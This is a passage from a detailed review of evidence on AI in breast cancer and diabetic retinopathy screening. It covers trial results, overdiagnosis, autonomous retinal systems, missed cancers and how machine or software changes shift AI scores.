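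Whether a person should still read the low-risk images depends on what else radiologists could do with the time. For ordinary mammograms, where the AI cleared only two cancers in nearly 10,800 examinations, there is a fair argument for spending it on the high-scoring images instead. The argument is weaker for tomosynthesis. A person reading the low-risk images might also notice if the AI started to fail, for example after a change of mammography machine. Without that check, the programme would not find out until interval cancers appeared.

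Elías-Cabot and colleagues accept that something has to replace this check. They call for automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance before any programme leaves images unread, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. ScreenPoint Medical notes that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers this use.

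As in ScreenTrustCAD, the paired design rules out comparing interval cancers between the two methods. The count of 11 cancers is also imprecise, because chance alone could easily produce half as many or nearly twice as many if the trial were repeated.

### Early catches or harmless cancers

All three studies found at least one more cancer per 1,000 women with AI, but some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that estimates of the share of screen-detected breast cancers that are overdiagnosed already range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method. No one has measured how AI changes this share. MASAI's outcomes did not include overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez points out.

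In situ cancers are more likely than invasive ones to be harmless, though some would become invasive if left alone. In PRAIM, the detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 for in situ cancers and from 4.8 to 5.2 for invasive cancers, though the invasive increase could have been due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers were therefore in situ. Among invasive cancers, the least aggressive grade became more common and the most aggressive grade less common. In AITIC, in situ cancers rose by 35% (about 14 extra cancers) and invasive ones by 10.1% (about 16 extra). In situ cancers made up only about a fifth of those found by ordinary double reading in AITIC.

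Another figure from PRAIM makes this pattern less worrying. Of the 204 cancers diagnosed after a safety-net warning, 61 (30%) were in situ, almost the same share as among the cancers that only the second reader found in the English cohort (30.5%). These 204 are the cancers most directly attributable to the AI, so its extra detections may be no more prone to overdiagnosis than a human second reader's. The larger share in the adjusted totals could partly reflect how radiologists chose their cases.

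In MASAI, most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Their invasiveness does support that view, but their small size and the clear lymph nodes support it much less, because a dangerous cancer caught early and a harmless one that would never have grown would both look like that. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, gives stronger support in Healthcare in Europe's article, where she says the extra detections also included relatively more aggressive cancers.

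The number of interval cancers partly indicates whether the extra cancers found at screening would soon have caused symptoms. Radiologists found about 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, or about 33 fewer at the optimistic end of the confidence interval. So most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. They might have been found at the next screening round, years later, or never.

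Results from later rounds would help separate these possibilities. If the extra cancers were early catches, radiologists should find more cancers in the control group than in the AI group at the next round, and the two totals should gradually converge. If the AI group's total is still higher many years later, the remaining difference is probably overdiagnosis. But convergence would not prove that the extra cancers were dangerous, because screening could also find harmless tumours in the control group two years later. This is quite likely in Sweden, where the next mammogram may be read with AI.

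PRAIM may provide a more direct answer. Its radiologists rejected 1,156 safety-net warnings about images the AI had marked as highly suspicious, and the researchers plan to follow up these cases for two to three years. If many of these women develop invasive interval cancers, the rejected warnings were missed chances to treat dangerous disease earlier. If very few do, the radiologists were right to reject most of the warnings, and acting on more of them would mainly cause more false alarms and overdiagnosis.

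## Retinal screening with no human reader

An autonomous AI reads the photographs of some people screened for diabetic eye damage, with no human reader. In the Spanish AITIC trial, ordinary double reading still protected the women whose mammograms the AI cleared.

AI screens retinas without a human reader in two different settings. In American doctors' offices, it tests people who might otherwise have no eye examination. In national programmes such as Scotland's, it does a level of grading that people used to do. The same AI could therefore greatly improve screening in a doctor's office but make it worse in a national programme.

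### IDx-DR in a doctor's office

The first autonomous system was IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced its authorisation on 11 April 2018, according to the American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018). Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the procedure in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*.

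A member of the office staff takes two photographs of each retina with a Topcon NW400 camera. One is centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the middle of the macula. The operators in the trial had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. The photographs go over the internet to a server, where one algorithm checks their focus, colour, exposure and field of view. If they aren't good enough, the operator retakes them. After three failed attempts, the patient gets eye drops to widen the pupils, and the operator can try up to three more times.

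Once the photographs pass, IDx-DR's separate detectors search them for typical signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, small bleeds and fatty deposits. Most are convolutional neural networks, which the developers trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another algorithm, trained to combine the detectors' outputs, produces the result. England's grading software instead applies written rules to turn a list of abnormalities into a grade.

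The office gets one of two results within seconds. Either the AI has detected "more than mild" retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or the patient should be retested in 12 months. There is no category for doubtful cases, so a patient just below the threshold gets the same result as one with a healthy retina. Someone with mild retinopathy should also get the negative result, but in England would have a grade of R1 on record.

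### The pivotal trial

The trial behind the authorisation took place at ten American primary care practices in 2017. Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had no known retinopathy and no symptoms such as blurred vision. IDx, the software's maker, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder. An outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the data were final.

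After the office staff had finished, a professional photographer took wide-angle stereo photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the staff's images had. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which grades images for major eye trials, assessed these photographs, and the majority view counted. Each patient also had optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that measures retinal thickness and so shows whether the macula is swollen.

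Of the 900 people, 819 had both an AI result and a complete reference grade. "Disease" in the table means more than mild retinopathy or a swollen macula, as judged from the reading centre's photographs:

| | Disease | No disease, or mild only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI result: refer | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| AI result: rescreen in 12 months | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The AI's sensitivity was about 87% and its specificity about 90%. The test was hard because the AI could miss disease outside its photographs. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, where experts graded the same photographs that the AI analysed.

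The paper's abstract gives a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, both from a statistical model. The FDA's summary of its decision, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, also reports the raw shares, 87.4% (173 out of 198) and 89.5% (556 out of 621). Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases of disease, and the model estimates what the specificity would have been without this change. The small difference in sensitivity matches a standard correction for small samples, which here amounts to adding half a person to those found and half to those missed (173.5 out of 199 is 87.2%).

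Other uncertainties are much larger. Forty people had an AI result or a quality failure but no complete reference grade. If the AI had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The paper also says the system exceeded a goal of 85% sensitivity. The estimate was above 85%, but its confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the formal test only required sensitivity to be convincingly above 75%.

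Judging from the published counts, 24 of the 25 people the AI missed had the lowest grade of retinopathy that counted as more than mild. The other had signs of swelling near the centre of the macula. The AI flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the advanced stage in which fragile new vessels grow. This is reassuring, but 16 is a small sample. An AI that missed one such case in six would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging all 16.

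The OCT scans revealed more misses by the AI, which had cleared three of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula. A human grader might have done no better with photographs alone, since the reading centre's experts recognised the swelling in only 6 of the 19 from their photographs. Together, the photographs and scans showed sight-threatening disease in 51 people, four of whom the AI missed.

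The AI produced a result for 96% of the people with a complete reference grade. The other 33 had unusable images even after eye drops, and 10 of them had disease. (The FDA's summary mostly gives 38 instead of 33, apparently because it classified five people differently.) The FDA instructs offices to retest such patients at once or refer them, because an unusable image can itself be a sign of an eye problem, such as a cataract. If an office does this, the 10 people with disease are as safe as if the AI had flagged them, and the whole procedure catches 183 of the 208 people with disease, or 88%, compared with 83% if the office does neither.

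The trial did not have a human grader read the AI's photographs, so it cannot show whether a person would have done better. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients and a different method, so they provide little evidence of how a trained grader would do with a good photograph.

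### Newer systems

The FDA cleared a second autonomous system, EyeArt, in 2020. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* summarises EyeArt's trial of 942 patients. A third system, AEYE-DS, needs only one photograph of each eye and also works with a handheld camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports the three studies behind AEYE-DS's two clearances.

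| | IDx-DR | EyeArt | AEYE-DS, desktop camera | AEYE-DS, handheld camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 96% | 93% | 92% and 93% |
| Specificity | 91% | 88% | 91% | 94% and 89% |
| Usable images | 96% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| No eye drops needed | 76% | 90% | 88% | 90% |

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, most of whom work for the maker of AEYE-DS, have only weak evidence for presenting their system as more accurate than IDx-DR. The published percentages imply that only 57 people in the desktop study had disease and that the AI missed four of them. With so few cases, chance could easily explain the six-point gap from IDx-DR's result. The paper reports a total of over 1,200 patients, but only about 900 different people took part, because the 317 people in the first handheld study had already been in the desktop study. The practical improvements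 look better supported. Far fewer patients need eye drops, which many primary care offices are reluctant to give, and the test takes a minute or two.

In these studies, 32% to 47% of the people the AI flagged did not have the disease. This is mostly because few people had it (12% in the desktop study and 24% in the IDx-DR trial), so even a modest false alarm rate among the rest produced many unnecessary referrals.

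AI cameras have worked less smoothly in routine use than in trials. Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reports on their use in 20 clinics of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. In just over 4,000 examinations, the camera got photographs good enough for a decision only 72% of the time. The rate of positive results was 18%, so examinations without any result outnumbered positive ones. Research staff in a trial make sure that every patient has a reference examination, but the AI helps patients who leave a busy clinic without a result only if someone arranges another appointment.

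Few Americans have had such a test so far. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report that the two older systems do less than 0.1% of US diabetic eye screening. They have a commercial interest in describing those products as impractical but cite independent research for the figure.

### Four systems on the same patients

Each maker's trial has its own patients, cameras and reference grading, so comparing them can mislead. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a better test, in which researchers ran four commercial systems on the same photographs of 689 people from a screening programme in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania. Graders from the English programme supplied the reference standard. They judged that 379 of the 689 needed referral. The numbers of people below are calculated from the published percentages:

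| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, of 379 | Referred needlessly, of 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medios AI/Remidio | 93.7% | 70.3% | 24 | 92 |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% | 31 | 84 |
| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% | 40 | 72 |
| Ophtai | 83.9% | 79.0% | 61 | 65 |

Across the four systems, higher sensitivity came with lower specificity. Much of the difference may therefore come from where each company set its threshold, and a programme could perhaps get similar results from all four by adjusting the thresholds. The study was too small to show which system was best. Three systems flagged all 93 people with proliferative disease, and SELENA+ missed one.

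When the researchers left out photographs that the human graders had found ungradable, sensitivity rose to between 91.2% and 96.6%. So some of the misses were people a human grader would have referred because their photographs were too poor to judge, but the AI accepted the photographs and cleared the patients. In an autonomous system, only the quality check can prevent this, and it can fail.

Specificity was also well below the figures in the American trials. A closer comparison for SELENA+ is an earlier study in Zambia, which found a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 89%, according to Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*. In Kilimanjaro the sensitivity was the same but the specificity was 16 points lower. Different patients, photographs or grading rules could explain the gap, and a clinic buying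 the system would not have known in advance which specificity to expect.

The researchers started with 26 systems, but several companies declined to take part or did not reply. If companies with weaker products were more likely to stay away, the four results make the market look better than it is.

### National programmes

Scotland has used automated grading since 2011. Its software, iGradingM, sorts photographs before any person sees them. It sends those that show any retinopathy, or that it cannot grade, to human graders, who review them in up to three levels. Portugal also uses AI for primary grading, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026).

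The Scottish software is more cautious than IDx-DR because it looks for any retinopathy, not only disease that needs a referral. An eye with severe disease usually has many bleeds and bulges, and the software would have to miss all of them to clear it. However, people still have to grade many photographs that show only mild changes.

England's programme still relies on human graders, who handle about 13 million images a year, according to *What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes*. In 2024 the committee, which advises ministers in all four UK countries, received a proposal to replace England's primary grader with AI. A person would grade every image the AI flagged or could not read, plus a random 10% of those it cleared.

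Replacing the primary grader with AI in England's retinal screening would remove more human review than replacing the second reader in breast screening. The primary grader is already the only person who looks at 90% of the photographs graded as clear. If AI graded them instead, nobody would look at them, and for those patients the English system would be as autonomous as IDx-DR.

The committee's external review, dated March 2026, found 72 publications on accuracy and concentrated on seven. The most informative was a large English study that ran several companies' algorithms on the programme's own photographs. Three systems (EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and one from NEC) were about as sensitive as human graders for disease that needs referral, across age and ethnic groups. All three had lower specificity than the graders.

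Lower specificity mainly adds to staff workload, since people check whatever the AI flags. For every 1,000 patients with healthy eyes, a drop of 10 percentage points would lead the AI to flag 100 more. A human grader would have seen a tenth of those anyway, so the extra work would be 90 patients. The reviewers also worry that secondary graders might behave differently if the AI sent them many more normal photographs.

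The choice of product could matter a great deal for the most serious cases. Ophthalmology Breaking News' *First-of-Its-Kind Platform Evaluates AI Fairness and Accuracy in Diabetic Eye Disease Screening* reports that the algorithms in the English evaluation were 95.8% to 99.5% accurate on proliferative disease. England's urgent referral rate of 0.4% comes to roughly 8,900 people a year. If all of them had proliferative disease, the least sensitive algorithm would miss about 375 a year and the most sensitive about 45, before the 10% sample caught a few. Human graders also miss some of these cases, but it is hard to say how many. Studies like this score the AI against human grades, so if the AI flags a case the graders missed, it counts as an AI error.

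The review concluded that some systems meet the UK National Screening Committee's criteria on accuracy, but that the criteria on effectiveness in practice and on cost were not met. The only studies of how AI affects a working programme came from Spain and the United States, and no new British study had looked at value for money. The committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) opened a consultation on these findings, which closed on 3 August 2026. At that point the committee did not recommend automated grading, although the review suggested testing the better systems in real NHS services.

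*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* describes a Singaporean study that tested AI on nearly 72,000 images from the country's national screening programme and ten other groups of patients. The area under the curve was 0.936 for disease that needs referral and 0.958 for sight-threatening disease. This is the chance that the AI gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AI therefore ranks cases well, but the area under the curve does not show how many patients it would miss at the threshold a programme has to choose.

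### The Tanzanian trial

Accuracy studies don't measure whether patients go to their referral appointments, but a referral helps only if they do. From 2010 to 2020, a mobile team photographed the eyes of people at diabetic clinics around Kilimanjaro. A trainee eye doctor graded the photographs at the regional hospital, usually a few weeks later, and staff then tried to reach patients by phone or text message. Cleland and colleagues report that only 42% of those referred came to the hospital.

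A randomised trial tested whether an immediate result would help. In the AI group, SELENA+ graded the photographs on the spot, and a member of the screening team told patients the result and counselled them face to face. In the other group, a trainee eye doctor graded the photographs as before, and patients received the result and the same counselling script by phone, typically two to four weeks later.

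The results came out in October 2026. The trial included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. Of the people whose disease needed referral, 35.9% in the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% in the standard group. Those who attended went after an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 in the standard group.

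Under the trial's protocol, English-certified graders who didn't know the other results decided afterwards which patients had needed referral. A patient whom the AI wrongly cleared would therefore normally count as someone who needed a specialist and did not see one. The gain of almost 18 points already accounts for the AI's misses.

Patients in the AI group also got their result at once and in person, which a human grader in the clinic could have provided too. There were too few graders for that, which is why the researchers turned to AI. The trial shows that this way of running a screening service works better than sending photographs away, but not that the AI reads them better than the trainee doctors.

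A small trial in Rwanda also suggests that people are more likely to take up a referral if they get the result sooner. The AI had flagged 275 people as needing referral, and the researchers randomly assigned them to hear this immediately or to wait for a human grading. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that 51.5% of those who heard immediately took up the referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. The difference was only just statistically significant. The measure also favours the AI more than Tanzania's does, because it excludes people whom the AI missed.

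The eight-week limit probably exaggerates the Tanzanian gain somewhat. A patient who learned of the referral after four weeks had only four weeks left to attend, and some may have come after the limit. The delay in giving results would also explain most of the 26-day difference in how soon people attended. Even so, the gap in attendance is large, and seeing a specialist sooner is useful in itself.

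In the AI group, 64% of those who needed a specialist still did not see one within eight weeks. The trial was too small to show whether more people had treatment or kept their sight.

### When the alternative is no examination

Supporters of autonomous AI argue that, even if it misses one case in eight, it should not be compared with a careful human grader when nobody would otherwise examine the patient's eyes. There are many such people. About 80% of people with diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries, where screening programmes are often limited or absent, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. In the United States, fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended.

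In screening for retinopathy, giving everyone a good test is better than giving half of them a perfect one. If 1,000 people with diabetes visit their family doctor, 120 of them might have retinopathy that needs a specialist. If half of the 1,000 see an eye specialist who never misses a case, the specialist finds 60. If IDx-DR tests all 1,000 with the accuracy it had in its trial, it flags about 105 of the 120, along with 82 people who don't need a referral.

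The AI's advantage shrinks in less favourable conditions. If only 72% of people have usable photographs, as in the Boston clinics, the AI flags about 75 of the 120, and another 34 depend on the clinic following up the failed test. If patients then attend as rarely as they did in Tanzania, only about 43 of the 120 reach a specialist soon, which is far better than none but fewer than the 60 who went to a specialist in the first place.

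The argument also assumes that patients get the AI test in addition to any visits to an eye specialist. Some patients who would have gone to a specialist may decide that a negative result from their family doctor is enough. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 do this. The group as a whole still gains for retinopathy, because about 48 of those 400 would have had the disease and the AI finds 105 people with it overall. But the AI doesn't check for other eye diseases, so those 400 people lose a check for glaucoma, which slowly destroys sight by damaging the optic nerve.

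The IDx-DR trial gives a rough idea of how often screening without a human reader could miss other eye diseases. The reading centre noticed an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 of the 819 people, and the AI did not flag six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma. Another 26 people had deposits or wasting of the retina that can indicate macular degeneration, and the AI cleared half of them. These numbers are small, and the trial was not designed to study other diseases. It also excluded people who had already noticed symptoms.

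According to the FDA's label, IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma or anything else besides retinopathy, and patients should keep seeing an eye specialist. The assessment of harm from missed retinopathy in the summary that Innolitics reproduces relies on the same advice, on the grounds that an annual eye examination will catch some of the cases the AI misses. But the main benefit claimed in the summary is better access to screening, which matters most to people who do not have annual eye examinations and are therefore the least likely to have the AI's mistakes caught.

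The FDA's other safeguard is the next test. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a case that the AI misses this year may be easier to detect next year. Repeating the test sooner would add little, because a patient whom the AI wrongly clears would probably get the same wrong result the next day. In a separate study, 24 people each went through the whole procedure ten times, and the result never changed for 23 of them.

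Patients have to come back for another test, and a negative result might make that less likely. In the IDx-DR trial, 25 of the 581 people with a negative result, or about one in 23, had disease. Unlike someone who has never had an eye test, a person with a negative result has a result to rely on, and might put off the next test or ignore new floaters or blurred vision. The trials of IDx-DR and AEYE-DS can't show how often this happens, because they compared each patient's result with a reference examination at about the same time and did not follow patients afterwards.

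The Boston group is trying to address one of these gaps by adding a glaucoma check to the same visit, as Bonavitacola describes. Staff measure eye pressure, an AI examines the photograph, and a visual field test in a virtual reality headset is meant to keep false alarms from overwhelming specialists. So far, 217 people have enrolled, and the team has referred 24 of them for a full examination.

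## Cases the AI misses with confidence, and changes that affect every image

An AI can miss a cancer in a single image because the tumour looks much like the tissue around it. It can also misjudge thousands of images because a clinic has bought a new machine or updated the software on an old one. A human reader might catch the single miss, but errors caused by a change in equipment or software show up only in the programme's statistics, sometimes years later.

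### What a low score means

If a tumour shows few of the patterns that the AI learned to associate with cancer, the AI will give the image a low score, as it does for healthy tissue. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether an image is clearly normal or contains a kind of cancer the AI has not learned to recognise.

The numbers are also easy to misread. Transpara's scores from 1 to 10 are ranks, so a score of 7 means that the image looked more suspicious than about 60% of others, which is very different from a 70% chance of cancer. Some systems produce something closer to a probability, but Kelly and colleagues found that Google's scores were not perfectly calibrated. (In a perfectly calibrated system, 2% of the women who score 0.02 have cancer.)

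Even perfect calibration holds only on average. Suppose 7,000 women get low scores and seven of them have cancer, a risk of 1 in 1,000. Suppose 100 of these women have an unusual kind of breast tissue that the AI reads badly, and five of the seven cancers are in this group. The risk for those 100 women is 1 in 20, but their scores are as low as everyone else's. Knowing how far to trust the score on a particular image requires further information, such as how well the AI has done on similar images. In the Spanish AITIC trial, for example, a low score seemed to rule out cancer much less reliably in tomosynthesis than in ordinary mammograms.

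### How many cancers get low scores

Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven studies published between 2019 and 2022, with 447,676 examinations in total. Five of the studies used versions of Transpara. Four of those five give separate counts for cancers found at screening or had no interval cancers in their data:

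| Country | Scores counted as low | Screen-detected cancers with a low score | Interval cancers with a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1–7 | 9 of 114 (8%) | Not included |
| Spain | 1–7 | 0 of 98 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Sweden | 1–5 | 7 of 68 (10%) | Not included |
| Norway | 1–9 | 99 of 752 (13%) | 113 of 205 (55%) |

The fifth study, from Denmark, combined the two groups, and 105 of its 1,118 cancers (9%) scored below 5.

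AI seldom gave low scores to cancers that radiologists had found. It gave low scores much more often to interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, so many cancers are hard for both people and AI to detect. The pooled error rates in the review look far smaller, from 0.02% to 0.12% depending on the threshold, because Zeng and colleagues divided the misses by all examinations, including those of healthy women. These studies had fewer than 10 cancers per 1,000 examinations, so an error rate of 0.12% means that AI missed more than one cancer in ten.

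All of these studies used old versions of the software. In Norwegian data, a newer version gave its top score to more of the screen-detected cancers, but not to more of the interval cancers.

Of the 212 low-scoring cancers in the Norwegian study, 187 (88%) were invasive, compared with 84% of the cancers that got the top score. The low-scoring cancers tended to be smaller.

All seven in the Swedish study were invasive too. Three were low-grade tumours of 7 mm or less, but three others measured 20 mm. Six of the seven appeared as spiculated masses in dense breasts. A spiculated mass has spikes radiating from its edge and is one of the best-known signs of breast cancer, so a reader would not need to be exceptional to notice at least some of these cancers.

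### How many of the misses a radiologist could see

RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* describes a Korean study of 1,097 invasive cancers in 1,082 women. A commercial AI failed to mark the precise location of 14% of the cancers, which the study counted as misses. It was more likely to miss cancers that were small, low-grade, in dense tissue or outside the usual areas of the breast. Hormone receptor-positive cancers, which make up about 70% of all breast cancers, had the highest miss rate.

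Radiologists judged that 95 of the 154 cancers the AI missed were "actionable", according to Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers*, which suggests that the mammograms showed enough to justify action. Radiologists had also missed about a third of the 154, so human readers caught roughly 100 cancers that the AI did not. However, all the women in the study had cancer, and faint signs are easier to find in hindsight.

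A smaller study gives less reason to expect the remaining reader to catch the cancers an AI misses. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, 14 radiologists reviewed 15 cancers that an AI had scored below 10 out of 100. They rated cancer very likely in only 41 of their 210 assessments and the abnormality very visible in only 36. They also agreed poorly with each other. The researchers had included a cancer if at least one earlier reader had flagged it, so other readers may well have missed many of these. The 40 cancers lost in Kelly and colleagues' simulated swap could include similar cases, in which one particular reader happened to notice something.

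The most recent evidence on interval cancers comes from a Norwegian study, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), in which three experienced radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers. They also had the later diagnostic images and knew where each cancer was. They found obvious signs of cancer in 8 cases, subtle signs of varying significance in 19, and nothing that warranted a recall in the other 19.

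A recent version of Transpara gave 19 of the 46 cancers a score between 1 and 7. Even with hindsight, the radiologists could see nothing suspicious in 12 of those 19, and they saw an obvious cancer in only one. Most of the low scores therefore reflect the limits of the image, and a human second reader would have missed these cancers as well.

The scores of 8 to 10 were less useful than they look, because the AI marked the right place in only 16 of these 27 cases and the wrong place in 11. Of the eight cancers with obvious signs, it marked five correctly, marked the wrong place in two and gave one a low score. One 57-year-old woman's images from 2018 showed a mass, but the AI marked a different place, and doctors diagnosed an 18 mm high-grade invasive cancer the following year. Her case would probably have counted as a success for the AI if only the scores had been checked.

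Interval cancers can't show how often the AI misses cancers that radiologists catch, because radiologists had cleared all of these patients at screening. The ASCO Post reports a separate analysis of 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations in which an AI correctly located 84.4% of the cancers that radiologists had found and failed on about one in six.

Retinal studies have recorded a few serious misses, such as those by SELENA+ and IDx-DR described earlier, but the studies mostly give counts, with little description of the eyes involved.

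### High scores on healthy women

A very high score can be wrong too. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examines 120 mammograms that two AIs had both placed in their top 5%, from women who were not diagnosed with cancer in the following six years. In about 70% of them, the AI had marked only calcifications, mostly faint, hazy specks. None of the marks was on a spiculated mass, the most common sign in a comparison group of 120 high-scoring cancers.

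The reviewing radiologists judged 56 of 60 cases to be plainly negative when they had earlier mammograms, but only 35 of 60 when they didn't. The sample excluded any mammogram that either original reader had doubted, so it provides little evidence about false alarms that a human reader would also raise.

The two AIs came from different developers, yet both ranked this highly 252 cancer-free examinations that met the study's other conditions. In the cancer group, both AIs marked the wrong place in the same single case. These shared errors add to the earlier doubt about how much diversity a second product would bring. Unlike most confident misses, confident false alarms reach arbitrators, who can reject them.

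### A threshold set on images from 2016

In the second phase of their study, Kelly and colleagues connected Google's AI to two London screening services with 12 sites between them. From late November 2023 to early February 2024, the AI read the mammograms of 9,266 women as they came in. Nobody used its results in the women's care. The researchers had set the AI's initial thresholds using historical images from 2016.

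After about two weeks, they saw that the AI was flagging far too many women and raised the thresholds:

| | AI, first threshold | First reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the AI to flag at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader did. With the new threshold, the AI stayed within this limit at the first service, but at the second service it still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader did.

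The AI could still tell cancers from healthy breasts as well as before. Its area under the curve (AUC), the measure of ranking used earlier for retinal AI, was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, counting only cancers found at screening. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show whether the threshold is in the right place.

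Suppose four healthy women score 10, 20, 30 and 40, a woman with cancer scores 60, and the AI flags anyone who scores above 50. If a new machine shifts every score by the same amount, the order stays the same, but the AI may flag different women. If the scores rise by 15 points, one healthy woman scores 55 and the AI flags her too. If they fall by 15 points, the woman with cancer scores 45 and the AI clears her.

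Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes for the change in London. The services had begun using a newer model of mammography machine, and in the older images the AI had already flagged 10.9% of women imaged on that model, compared with 6.3% on the previous model. The human readers had also changed since 2016 and now recalled fewer healthy women, especially at the second service. The mix of women screened may have differed too.

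Moving the threshold is quick because it doesn't change the network. But the researchers did not yet know which women had cancer, so they used the share of women flagged as a substitute measure. Getting that share right doesn't guarantee that the AI still flags the right women. The whole prospective phase included only 73 cancers, too few to check this properly. Kelly and colleagues think a larger change in how machines produce images might require retraining the AI.

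### Why weekly figures hide smaller changes

The first threshold was so far off that two weeks were enough to reveal the error. A smaller error would have been much harder to see because results at both services varied a lot from week to week.

The smaller service contributed about 400 women a week. If the AI normally flags 6.5% of them, it flags an average of 26 a week, but the weekly count will often vary by chance between 16 and 36. A real rise to 7.5% would add only four flags a week and would take about three months to detect reliably. Changes in who attends add more variation.

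Cancers are far rarer, and the smaller service found about three a week during the study. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, which would take at least a year to collect at that rate. Checking each type of machine or each ethnic group separately would take much longer.

### A software upgrade in Scotland

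A change too small for anyone to think of as new equipment can have a large effect. Before the GEMINI study, researchers ran the same product, Mia, on 55,916 past mammograms from Grampian. At the threshold its developer had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. The developer had not previously tested Mia on the model of mammography machine used in Grampian.

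The developer then used local images to choose a new threshold, but the AI's recall rate still jumped partway through the data. The jump came on a different date for each of four machines, and information stored with the images showed that each date matched an upgrade to that machine's own software.

| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 8–13% | 24–39% |
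| First human reader | 4–7% | 3–8% |

The machines changed at different times, so a change in the women attending is very unlikely to be the explanation. The AI stayed the same throughout, and whatever the upgrade did to the images apparently did not affect the human readers. With a separate threshold for each software version, the AI's overall recall rate fell to 13.0%. The AI then flagged 91.4% of the screen-detected cancers in the test data, compared with 86.1% for the first reader.

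Ordinary computer faults can also affect many women at once. De Vries and colleagues found that in GEMINI, old code that ended a session after 30 minutes of inactivity had kept 4,992 women's images from reaching the AI. A fault like that is easier to notice than a shift in scores because the results are missing.

### How much accuracy varies from place to place

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of AI reading mammograms alone, with 1.2 million examinations. The average AUC was 0.89, with a confidence interval of 0.86 to 0.92, which describes the uncertainty about the average. The prediction interval matters more to a programme thinking of buying an AI, because it gives the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall. It ran from 0.73 to 0.96.

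At the top of that range, the AI would rank a woman with cancer above a healthy woman 96% of the time. At the bottom, it would do so 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers found no sign that newer studies had better results than older ones.

This spread probably exaggerates how much a single product varies between clinics. The studies tested different products and didn't all count the same cancers, which can change the results greatly. Kelly and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 54.1% for Google's AI, but this rose to 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at screening. The AI's performance was also fairly steady across the five services in that study, each of which had its own threshold based on local images. So the range of 0.73 to 0.96 is a good reason to test an AI locally before using it, but it doesn't reliably predict how any one product will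 perform.

Ciurescu and colleagues also warn against relying on the AUC, because it averages performance over every threshold, including ones no screening programme would use.

### When the scores fall

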